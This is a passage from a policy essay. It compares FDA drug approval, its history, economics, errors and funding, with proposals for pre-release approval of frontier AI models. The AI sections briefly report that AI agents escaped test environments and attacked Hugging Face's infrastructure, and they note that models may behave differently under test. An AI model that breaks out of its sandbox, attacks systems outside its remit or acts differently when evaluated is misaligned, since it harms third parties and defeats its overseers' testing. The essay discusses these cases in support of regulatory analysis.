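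AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA has much less power after it approves a drug than before, and a weaker record of using that power. A company must satisfy the agency before it can earn any revenue from a drug, but once the drug is approved, the FDA has to make the case for taking that revenue away. Doctors and insurers offer some further protection, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust.

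### How the FDA got these powers

The United States built this system in stages. The first federal drug law, in 1906, followed years of press reports about adulterated food and quack medicines rather than a single disaster. It required some truth in sellers' claims but didn't require drugs to be safe or to work, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains. Companies could sell a new drug without permission.

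Even false claims were hard to punish, because the government had to show that the seller knew the product was worthless. The FDA's own history describes Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. Barlett won in court even though the government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the law didn't require it to test the mixture first. The mixture killed 107 people by the FDA's count, many of them children. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed it in 1938, the year after the deaths, and it required companies to show the FDA that a new drug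 was safe before selling it.

But the new law had a serious weakness. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days of the application, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*. An overworked reviewer could let a dangerous drug through by missing the deadline. When the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, she was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

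One of the first applications Kelsey reviewed was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the safety evidence poor and kept asking the manufacturer, Merrell, for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, and Merrell withdrew its application. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. But companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors to try on their patients, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA later found 17 cases of related birth defects in the United States.

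Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, get the informed consent of trial volunteers and report serious side effects after approval. The FDA also had to approve a drug before a company could sell it. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object, which is still the rule for starting a trial today.

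In 1962, as in 1938, reformers already had a bill when a disaster won it enough votes to pass. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted the 1962 bill to control drug prices, but Congress dropped that part and added safeguards that the FDA had drafted with thalidomide in mind.

### Why a veto makes firms test more

Drug companies would do some testing even without a regulator, since a harmful drug brings lawsuits and a bad reputation. But Carpenter and Ezell expect companies to test more when a regulator demands stronger evidence than the companies would require on their own.

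Suppose a safe drug is worth 100 to the firm and 100 to the public, while a harmful drug loses the firm 50 and does 400 worth of harm to the public. If *p* is the chance that the drug is safe, the firm expects to profit from selling it when 100*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), so it will sell once it is about 33% sure the drug is safe. A regulator acting for the public compares 100*p* with 400(1 − *p*) and wants to be 80% sure. Between 33% and 80%, the firm wants to sell but the regulator refuses, so the firm can get the drug to market only by testing it further.

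Now suppose the firm is 60% sure. If it sells at once, it can expect to gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. The public can expect to lose 100, because 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −100.

One more trial would cost the firm 20. A safe drug passes this trial 90% of the time, and a harmful one 20% of the time. The drug therefore has a 54% chance of being safe and passing, and an 8% chance of being harmful and passing. If it passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 87% (54 out of 62), which satisfies the regulator. If it fails, the chance falls to 16%, and even the firm no longer wants to sell it.

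If the firm tests first, it can expect to gain 0.54 × 100 − 0.08 × 50 = 50, or 30 after paying for the trial. Without a regulator, it would rather sell at once and gain 40. With a regulator, it can't sell at once, so it runs the trial, since 30 is better than nothing. The most it would pay for the trial rises from 10 to 50. The public, which could expect to lose 100 from an immediate sale, can now expect to gain 22.

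The example assumes that the company and the regulator agree on how likely the drug is to be safe. In practice the company usually knows more, so it may be tempted to hide bad news. Inspections help prevent this, and so do the company's plans for future drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make more of their profit from new drugs than from old ones, partly because patents run out. A company that expects to submit many more applications to the FDA has a good reason to keep the agency's trust.

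The veto can also stop good drugs. If the extra trial cost 60 instead of 20, the firm would abandon the pill, even though it had a 60% chance of being safe.

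## Has drug regulation worked, and what has it cost?

The FDA's veto has kept useless and dangerous drugs off the American market, but it has also delayed good ones and probably prevented some. Researchers have argued since the early 1970s about which effect is larger. This is hard to settle because a bad approval leaves much more evidence than a bad refusal.

### Two ways to make a mistake

A regulator can approve a drug it should have refused, or refuse or delay one it should have approved. Statisticians call a wrong approval a *Type I error* and a wrong refusal a *Type II error*. With a trial of a given size, the regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A larger trial reduces both risks, but it takes longer, and patients outside the trial have to wait for the result.

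The usual clinical trial design gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing and a drug that works as well as the trial's designers hope about an 80% chance, so about one in five such effective drugs would fail. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that these numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where throwing away a good product does far less harm than rejecting a good medicine.

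People harmed by an approved drug can often name it, sue the company and testify before Congress, but people who die while a good drug is awaiting approval usually don't know it exists. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes an FDA commissioner who told Congress that the agency could not find one hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised approvals were so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them. Officials who want to avoid criticism therefore have a good reason to ask for another study before approving a drug.

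### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

American companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of this drop came from the 1962 law, which made companies prove that their drugs worked.

Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, in which companies introduce more drugs when the market for prescriptions and doctors' services grows, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. That was 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. A comparison with Britain, which had not tightened its rules as much, provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61,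 but about half as many in 1966–71.

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were all useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, they would have learned from experience and stopped, and sales of new drugs would have dropped within a few years, but sales hardly changed. He also checked the American Medical Association's assessments, which raised doubts about 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, either because they might not work or because something cheaper would do, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The later drugs look better, but Peltzman calculated that patients had spent fairly little on the bad ones.

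He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million in 1970 in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. The law saved them at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and less than half that if doctors learned from experience. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs.

The fall in new drugs is real, but Peltzman's model is weak evidence that the law caused all of it. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounts for that earlier drop, but a model with three variables can fit only 15 yearly observations fairly easily. The FDA told the Senate that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. According to Seidman, Peltzman replied that the FDA's definition of importance was subjective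 and that an unpublished version of its list did show a significant change.

A bigger problem with Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is that it leaves out the products on which the law may have saved patients the most money. After 1962 the government asked 30 panels of experts to review the drugs that the FDA had approved on safety evidence alone. The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and after further study the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. Peltzman found far fewer bad drugs, partly because he excluded combinations of existing ingredients, which the medical association often criticised. Combinations made up most of the other new products, and introductions of those fell from about 298 a year to 94.

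Doctors and patients also don't always learn that a drug doesn't work. One of the reviewed ingredients was phenylephrine, a decongestant. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* reports that only a few of 14 studies of the oral form showed any benefit, and that its manufacturer had paid for most of them. The experts still declared it effective, and people went on buying it for another 50 years. This is evidence against Peltzman's faith in the market, but the regulator's own experts also failed.

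The study leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately and much more speculatively. An economist working for a government review panel later concluded that the available evidence did not allow a firm judgement about the 1962 law's overall effect on consumers, and that still seems right. Peltzman showed that strict regulation can be expensive, but not that Americans would have been better off without it.

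### Drugs that arrived late

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs instead of totals. He listed the new drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting useful drugs early than it had lost through side effects. People called the American delay the "drug lag".

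The FDA first told the Senate that Americans were missing nothing important. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau withdrew that claim and admitted that some foreign drugs offered modest gains in safety, effectiveness or convenience. Part of the delay came from one official. FDA staff told Seidman that this reviewer could block heart drugs, distrusted everything the companies said and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

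One of the best-known drugs missing from the American market was practolol, a heart drug that some people with asthma could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. But practolol caused serious eye damage and abdominal scarring in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. The slower American regulator had protected people from a danger that neither side had known about. One drug can't settle the argument, but practolol shows that patients don't necessarily lose out when a drug sold elsewhere is unavailable to them.

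In 2017 Congress renewed the fee programme for generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing medicines) and lowered barriers to making them. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the gain to consumers outweighed the harm to innovation. It also finds enormous net benefits from the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. This is strong evidence that delay can do serious harm, but it gives little support for skipping trials, because the makers still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time partly by overlapping stages and starting to manufacture before the results were in.

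### How strict should approval be?

A patient dying of pancreatic cancer has little to lose by trying a drug that may not work, and much less to lose from side effects than someone with a milder disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict drug approval should be for 25 deadly diseases to do the least total harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo explain the method in their earlier version. They measure the cost of refusing a good drug by the severity of the disease, from 0 to 1:

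severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Each figure covers one year, and a year lived with disability counts for more when the disability is worse. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, partly because prostate cancer already has good treatments. The harm from approving a bad drug is 0.07 for every disease, the score for the side effects of medical treatment in general.

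Suppose that, after the trial, *p* is the chance that the drug works. Refusing it has an expected cost of *p* × severity, and approving it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 0.07. The regulator should approve the drug if refusing would cost more, which happens when:

*p* > 0.07 / (0.07 + severity)

A 9% chance that a drug works is enough to approve it for pancreatic cancer, but the regulator should want about 58% for prostate cancer. The method is also used to choose the size of the trial, by weighing the value of more evidence against the harm to volunteers and the delay for everyone else. The table gives some of the 2015 results.

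| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for some others. So critics who call the FDA simply too cautious or too reckless miss much of the problem.

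The exact percentages are less reliable, because they assume that half of the drugs entering the trial work. If 60% did, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only 20 of 100 candidate drugs worked, the 27.9% standard would approve nearly all 20, along with about 22 useless ones. A 2.5% standard with a 90% chance of approving a drug that works would approve 18 good drugs and 2 useless ones. The method would give a stricter standard in that case, but only if the regulator knew that most of the drugs didn't work.

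The calculation also leaves out what patients pay for useless drugs and how a strict standard affects the amount of testing that companies choose to do.

The FDA has become more open to Bayesian analysis, which combines a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works (Undark, *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, 2026). The agency published guidance on it for medical devices in 2010 but has only now issued draft guidance for drugs, which mainly covers its use in judging safety and effectiveness. Bayesian analysis can make trials smaller, but a company could make a weak drug look better than it is by choosing its earlier evidence selectively.

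### The trials that doctors never saw

Drug companies must show the FDA every study in an application, but for a long time they could choose which ones to publish. To measure the difference, Erick Turner and colleagues searched the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had reviewed (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

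The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies published only 3 as negative or doubtful, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. A doctor who read the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

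This is *publication bias*, the tendency for good results to reach print more often than bad ones. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them. Each drug still beat a dummy pill when they combined the FDA's data. But the FDA had a much more accurate picture than the doctors prescribing the drugs, because the law had forced companies to give it their unfavorable results too. In 2007 Congress required companies to post the results of many trials in a public database, though not all companies have complied.

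Even complete publication would not remove the sponsor's influence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The manufacturer-funded studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality. Companies may be good at choosing promising drugs to test, but they can also compare a drug with a weak rival or a poorly chosen dose. A reviewer who checks only whether the company carried out the trial properly could miss this, so it matters that the FDA can object to the design before the trial begins.

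### Vioxx, unfinished studies and Aduhelm

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year, a trial by its maker, Merck, found that people taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA spent many months negotiating a warning, which reached the label in 2002. Merck kept selling the drug until another trial confirmed the danger in 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the risks seen in trials to national sales, so the total is rough, but even a tenth of it would be more than 8,000 cases.

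In 2000 the FDA had enough evidence to worry but little power to act on it short of forcing the drug off the market. In 2007 Congress let the agency order new studies and label changes, but it's unclear whether companies finish the research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do further research (31%), submitted another 8 studies for review, and left 51 unfinished. These figures cover drugs approved in a single year, soon after the law changed, and may not describe companies today. But a company has little reason to hurry research that might hurt sales of a drug already on the market.

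Unfinished studies matter most when the FDA approves a drug on weak evidence and relies on later research to confirm it. It did this in 2021 with Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed to be failing. A later analysis suggested a small benefit in one trial and none in the other. Ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers said the better trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh adviser was uncertain. The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be involved in the disease, and three advisers resigned in response.

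Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside trials, few doctors prescribed it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Doctors and Medicare could limit the damage from a weak approval only because they had the trial results and could refuse to prescribe or pay for the drug.

### Who pays the reviewers?

Until 1992, taxpayers paid for nearly all of the FDA's drug reviews, and the agency had too few staff to do them quickly. Congress then introduced the *user fee*, a payment from a regulated company that funds the regulator's review of its products. A company now pays more than $4 million to file a major application. In the early 2020s, fees covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

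A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or refuses it, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving it. The fees put pressure on the agency less directly, because every five years the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the fees. If Congress let them lapse, the agency would lose most of its money for reviewers. The current fee programme runs until September 2027.

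Research on the fees supports both sides. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and that any extra unsafe drugs had taken away at most 56,000. They calculated the benefit from sales, which assumes, as Peltzman did, that people mostly buy drugs that work. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and corrected figures showed a weaker link. The deadlines may be a bigger problem than the fees, because an FDA funded by taxpayers could make the same rushed decisions under the same deadlines.

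Reviewers may also go easy on companies that could hire them later. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 of the FDA's cancer-drug reviewers in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (2016). Of the 26 who left, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. But the study didn't test whether those 15 had been more lenient, and the effect of such moves on FDA decisions is not well documented. Companies might also want to hire strict reviewers, who know what the FDA will object to.

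*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It is easier to allege than to prove. In 1974, 11 FDA scientists accused their superiors of harassing reviewers who questioned new drugs. A government inquiry found in 1977 that senior officials had sidelined reviewers who were hostile to the industry, sometimes unlawfully, and that there had been some improper contacts with companies. Yet Seidman reports that the inquiry did not blame those contacts. The officials had decided for themselves that the reviewers were too hostile and that approvals should be easier to get, so the industry got what it wanted without controlling the agency.

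Politicians can also threaten a regulator's independence, as they did in 2025 through staff cuts and politically supervised reviews at the FDA. Fees gave the agency only partial protection. During the government shutdown that autumn, it could use fees it had already collected to keep reviewing earlier applications, but it couldn't accept new ones that required a fee.

### What to copy and what to avoid

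The FDA's power to demand all of a company's evidence before sales begin is the most useful part of drug regulation to copy. Without it, the agency would have known little more about antidepressants than what the journals published. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and that a regulator should judge benefits and harms together. The same small risk may be worth taking for a drug that saves lives but not for one that doesn't work.

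A new regulator should not hold every product to a single standard or make all-or-nothing decisions. Wardell suggested releasing some drugs earlier, but only to doctors and hospitals able to monitor them closely. In the 1970s senators proposed a similar conditional release. Such a release would get promising drugs to the patients who needed them most while limiting the damage if a drug turned out to be harmful. To keep companies from abandoning follow-up studies, the regulator could let the permission expire unless the studies were finished on time.

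The regulator should also keep the companies it regulates out of negotiations over its budget and deadlines. A compulsory levy at a rate set by law would still make the industry pay, but the regulator would not have to bargain for its income every few years. No single reviewer should be able to block a whole class of products for years without explaining why. The regulator should publish estimates of the harm caused by its delays as well as by its approvals, because people who suffer from a delay are unlikely to complain.

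## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

Calls for an "FDA for AI" are older than ChatGPT, and the people making them have wanted quite different things. Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed such an agency in *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) and published the full argument in a law review the next year. He wanted a federal agency to approve the most complex and dangerous algorithms, such as those that drive cars or run the power grid, before anyone could sell them. Makers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken steps against misuse. He thought lawsuits would work too slowly, because it is hard to trace an injury to an algorithm and then to a responsible person.

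By 2023 the debate had moved to general-purpose models. At a Senate hearing that May, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for "a safety review like we use [at] the FDA", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed that a company planning a large release be required to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data. Small releases for research might need only a simple registration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for an agency to license the most capable systems, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute also quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called such ideas a "dangerous regulatory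 recipe for technological stagnation".

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop studied the FDA more closely in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). They interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models mainly with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, which includes pacemakers. They particularly wanted AI developers to bear the burden of proof. Dunlop said in an interview that a drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe, whereas Britain's new AI Safety Institute had to find a model's dangers itself. A month later, the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* called an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor". The institute thought it more useful to ask which of the FDA's powers would suit which part of the AI industry.

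Hatheway returned to the comparison in May 2026, while the White House was considering whether to vet new models. Her main concern was independence, because even academics often depend on the developers for compute, and this dependence influences the questions they ask. She proposed a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, funded by governments and philanthropists and equipped with their own computers. The institutes would test models before and after release, try to reproduce the companies' safety claims and publish their findings.

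Her plan is more demanding than drug regulation in one way, because her institutes would do the testing themselves. But she doesn't give them the power to stop a release, even though she criticises the White House plan by arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She answers the objection that scrutiny would hold back innovation by arguing that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it widely, and cites a survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of it. The survey doesn't show that independent tests would make them less wary.

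### The argument behind the comparison

Most versions of the comparison depend on an argument like this:

1. The product can do serious harm.
2. Buyers can't discover the danger by examining the product or trying it for a while.
3. The seller knows more about the product than buyers do.
4. The seller gains if people think the product is safer or more useful than it is.
5. Therefore, someone independent of the seller should judge the evidence before the product reaches the public.

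The premises hold fairly well for frontier AI in 2026, as the break-in at Hugging Face and California's complaint about what OpenAI left out of its public reports suggest. Developers also need customers and investors to trust their models.

The third premise, though, is weaker for AI than for drugs. An AI developer knows more than its customers, but it may still know very little about the most important dangers. By the time a drug company applies for approval, it has usually tested the product on hundreds or thousands of people. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

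The objection that nobody fully understands how a large model works weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because researchers can show that a drug works without knowing how. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) makes this point and says the difficulty is instead that AI systems keep changing and behave differently in different surroundings, while a drug has a stable chemical composition.

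The argument gives a good reason to have an outside judge, but it doesn't show that the judge could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Without that ability, a veto would be close to guesswork. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make the FDA's veto workable, and in 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met them. They also said the situation could change, and it has partly changed since then.

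### What exactly would the regulator approve?

A drug regulator approves a particular molecule. Every pill contains the same one, so the regulator can apply evidence from thousands of patients to the next one. The law also defines what counts as a new drug.

It is harder to say what counts as one AI model than what counts as one drug. A developer can retrain a model slightly, change its standing instructions or connect it to new software tools, and each change can make it more or less dangerous. OpenAI's agents, for example, were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. For a regulator, the same trained parameters with and without that software are almost two different products. If one causes an accident, the regulator has to work out how far the lesson applies to the other.

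The regulator could deal with part of this problem by approving the model, its safeguards and its tools as one package, and requiring new tests after a major change. The FDA already lets medical device makers agree with it in advance on changes that won't need a new application. But this works only while the developer controls the package. With an open-weight model, any user can remove the safeguards.

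The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods fit specific applications best. A regulator can check whether a program finds tumours in X-rays because the task is defined and has a right answer. The FDA already approves medical devices that use AI. A general-purpose model is harder to check this way because nobody can list everything people might do with it.

This also makes the benefits hard to judge. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits for a stated use, but developers of general-purpose systems make few specific, testable claims, as the AI Now Institute notes. A regulator that looked only at harm would have no good way to decide how much risk to accept. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician's blog post, suggests that developers, like drug companies, should sell a model only for uses they have tested. That would greatly improve the evidence, but customers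 would lose much of what they are paying for.

### Who would have to apply?

Every drug trial has a sponsor that takes responsibility for it, and companies also have to identify themselves to get a patent. Carpenter and Ezell thought the main AI developers were also well known in 2024, but that outsiders knew much less about the AI industry than about banks or drug companies.

The situation is better now, because the largest developers are easy to identify and stock-market filings contain much more information about some of them. A regulator could easily find the company responsible for a closed frontier model.

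However, other companies often build products on these models, and they can make decisions that affect safety without the staff or information to test the result. Open-weight models are even harder to oversee, since thousands of people may modify the same one. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that open systems would be nearly impossible to regulate, but replies that only a handful of companies can afford to build the largest models. This is a reasonable answer as long as the regulator acts before a company publishes the weights, because afterwards there may be no one who can withdraw the model.

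### Can anyone count the harms?

Drug regulators usually know which dangers to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. Most of these harms occur often enough to study statistically.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. In the first, we can name an event but can't put a probability on it, as with a terrorist who uses a model to build a biological weapon. In the second, we can't even name the event. They compare tests of AI models to the "stress tests" that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Regulators checked whether an institution would survive various shocks, but none of the shocks included a severe enough fall in house prices. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour can similarly miss whatever nobody has thought of.

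The events of 2026 have made one kind of harm easier to count. Agents have now escaped from test environments many times, so a developer can measure how often this happens, change a safeguard and measure again. A regulator could set a limit on that rate, much as the FDA judges a side effect. But nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. Being able to measure harm is the condition that frontier AI is furthest from meeting, and a new law can't fix that directly.

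### Can a regulator see the tests and the training?

A drug trial is hard to run in secret because the FDA, an ethics committee and the doctors treating the volunteers all know about it. Companies have failed to report some trial results, but regulators at least know the trials took place.

A frontier developer can test a model entirely on its own computers, and outsiders may never hear of a test that goes badly. Regulators supervise banks much more closely. They receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But the FDA sees drug trials partly because the law requires companies to register them, and a similar law could require AI developers to announce important tests and keep full records.

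A regulator also needs to know that a product exists. Selling an unapproved medicine on a large scale is hard to hide, partly because insurers pay only for drugs they recognise. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs a huge data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments set a compute threshold, require oversight of every run above it, and let only participating developers buy the newest chips. The threshold would rise over time so that it still covered only a few models.

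As training gets more efficient, though, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A regulator would also learn little from the size of training runs about how a company uses the finished model internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, so a regulator that monitored only products on the market wouldn't have known about it.

Developers might also move to a country with weaker rules. Drug regulation gives some reason for hope, since European countries once had looser standards than the United States but tightened them, and many observers now consider Europe stricter. Stein adds that regulators with similar standards sometimes accept each other's drug approvals, and that India raised its standards to gain this acceptance. AI is a harder case because a badly tested drug sold in one country mostly harms people there, whereas an AI agent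 can attack a computer anywhere.

### Few companies are easier to supervise

The number of drug companies is large but manageable, and only some of them work on any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may partly depend on an industry having few firms, though they say this is unproven. Frontier AI easily meets this condition because it has five large American developers and fewer serious competitors abroad than the drug industry has.

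The concentration that worries critics of the AI industry would make strict approval, their preferred remedy, easier to run. With five developers, a regulator could assign a permanent team to each. Someone who wants both strict approval and many more frontier developers may have to compromise on one of them.

Approval could also keep the industry concentrated. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs would favour large companies. Javorsky says that in medicine, small companies often have the most original ideas but need a large company's money to get through the trials. Dunlop replies that chips and data already push AI towards a few large firms, so a regulator might as well supervise those firms strictly. He also points to the European Medicines Agency, which has an office that helps small companies and may reduce their fees.

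The cost of approval is uncertain. Stein cites an estimate by The Future Society, a nonprofit, that complying with the European Union's AI Act would add less than 2% to the cost of the riskiest general-purpose models, but he says those rules are weaker than FDA-style approval. Even a fairly expensive review might make little difference to a company that spends billions on a model, but it could put a university spin-off out of business. Marcus's exemption for small research releases would help the spin-off, provided that the release was actually harmless.

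### Would approval be too slow?

OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the FDA's median review time for a new drug is about 9.9 months. At its 2025 pace, OpenAI would release about 16 more models during a review of that length.

The same source uses the figure to defend regulation, because the median was 26.6 months before user fees paid for more FDA reviewers, and approvals rose as reviews got faster. Human trials take years mainly because bodies need time to respond to treatment. Software tests don't have this delay, and a developer can run thousands of them at once. Some tests involving people would still take months, but an AI regulator would not have to be as slow as the FDA.

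### Harm before sale, and harm to strangers

The most serious weakness in the comparison is the timing of the veto. A drug that fails its trials can be shelved without hurting anyone, but a model that a company decides not to sell can still escape from a test, help employees do something dangerous, or have its weights stolen. A regulator that waits until the company wants to sell the model may therefore act too late.

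Drug regulation already has an earlier checkpoint that AI regulators could copy. A company can give an untested drug to volunteers only if the FDA gives permission or raises no objection. For AI, the equivalent checkpoint might come before a very large training run, a model's first use inside the company, or a test that lets agents attack software. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would go further and require a safety case for a model's release before development began. That seems too early for a reliable safety case, because the developer wouldn't yet know what the model could do. Granting permission in several steps, each based on the latest evidence, would be closer to how drug trials work.

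A developer may also discover a danger after release. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, which is faster than collecting pills from pharmacies. But it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, a problem Javorsky raises by asking, "How do you recall bytes when something goes wrong?"

When a drug causes harm, it is mostly to the person who takes it. There are exceptions, such as the children whose mothers took thalidomide, but a patient usually bears the risk, stands to benefit, and can decide with a doctor whether to take the drug. AI can also put people at risk who never made that choice. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had nothing to gain from it. The AI Now Institute says that employers, police forces and banks often use AI on other people, who may not know about it.

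This weakens the kind of protection that doctors and insurers provide in medicine. Doctors have a duty to their patients, but an AI developer's business customers have no similar duty to strangers. If an agent works well for its owner but sometimes damages other people's computers, the owner may keep paying for it.

Drug trials also aren't designed to find out whether someone could use a drug as a weapon. According to the physician's blog post, AI developers would have to learn how to test for this from industries other than medicine. And unlike a molecule, a model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

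### Three thousand patients and one catastrophe

If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm is probably at most about 1 in 1,000. The blog post applies the same reasoning to the misuse of AI models. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a skilled group with $1 million could get a model to help with a biological weapon. It could hire 3,000 such groups to try. If they all failed, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar groups would succeed.

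Developers usually ask only a team of three to ten experts to try. If one team fails, the same calculation rules out only a success rate above 95%. If ten separate teams fail, it still rules out only a rate above 26%. These tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe.

At $1 million per group, the full experiment would cost $3 billion, about 100 times the physician's rough figure for a large drug trial. OpenAI could pay for it with about 6% of its compute commitment for 2026. But the experiment covers only one danger in one model. Repeating it for all 19 notable models OpenAI released in 2025 would cost $57 billion, more than the whole commitment.

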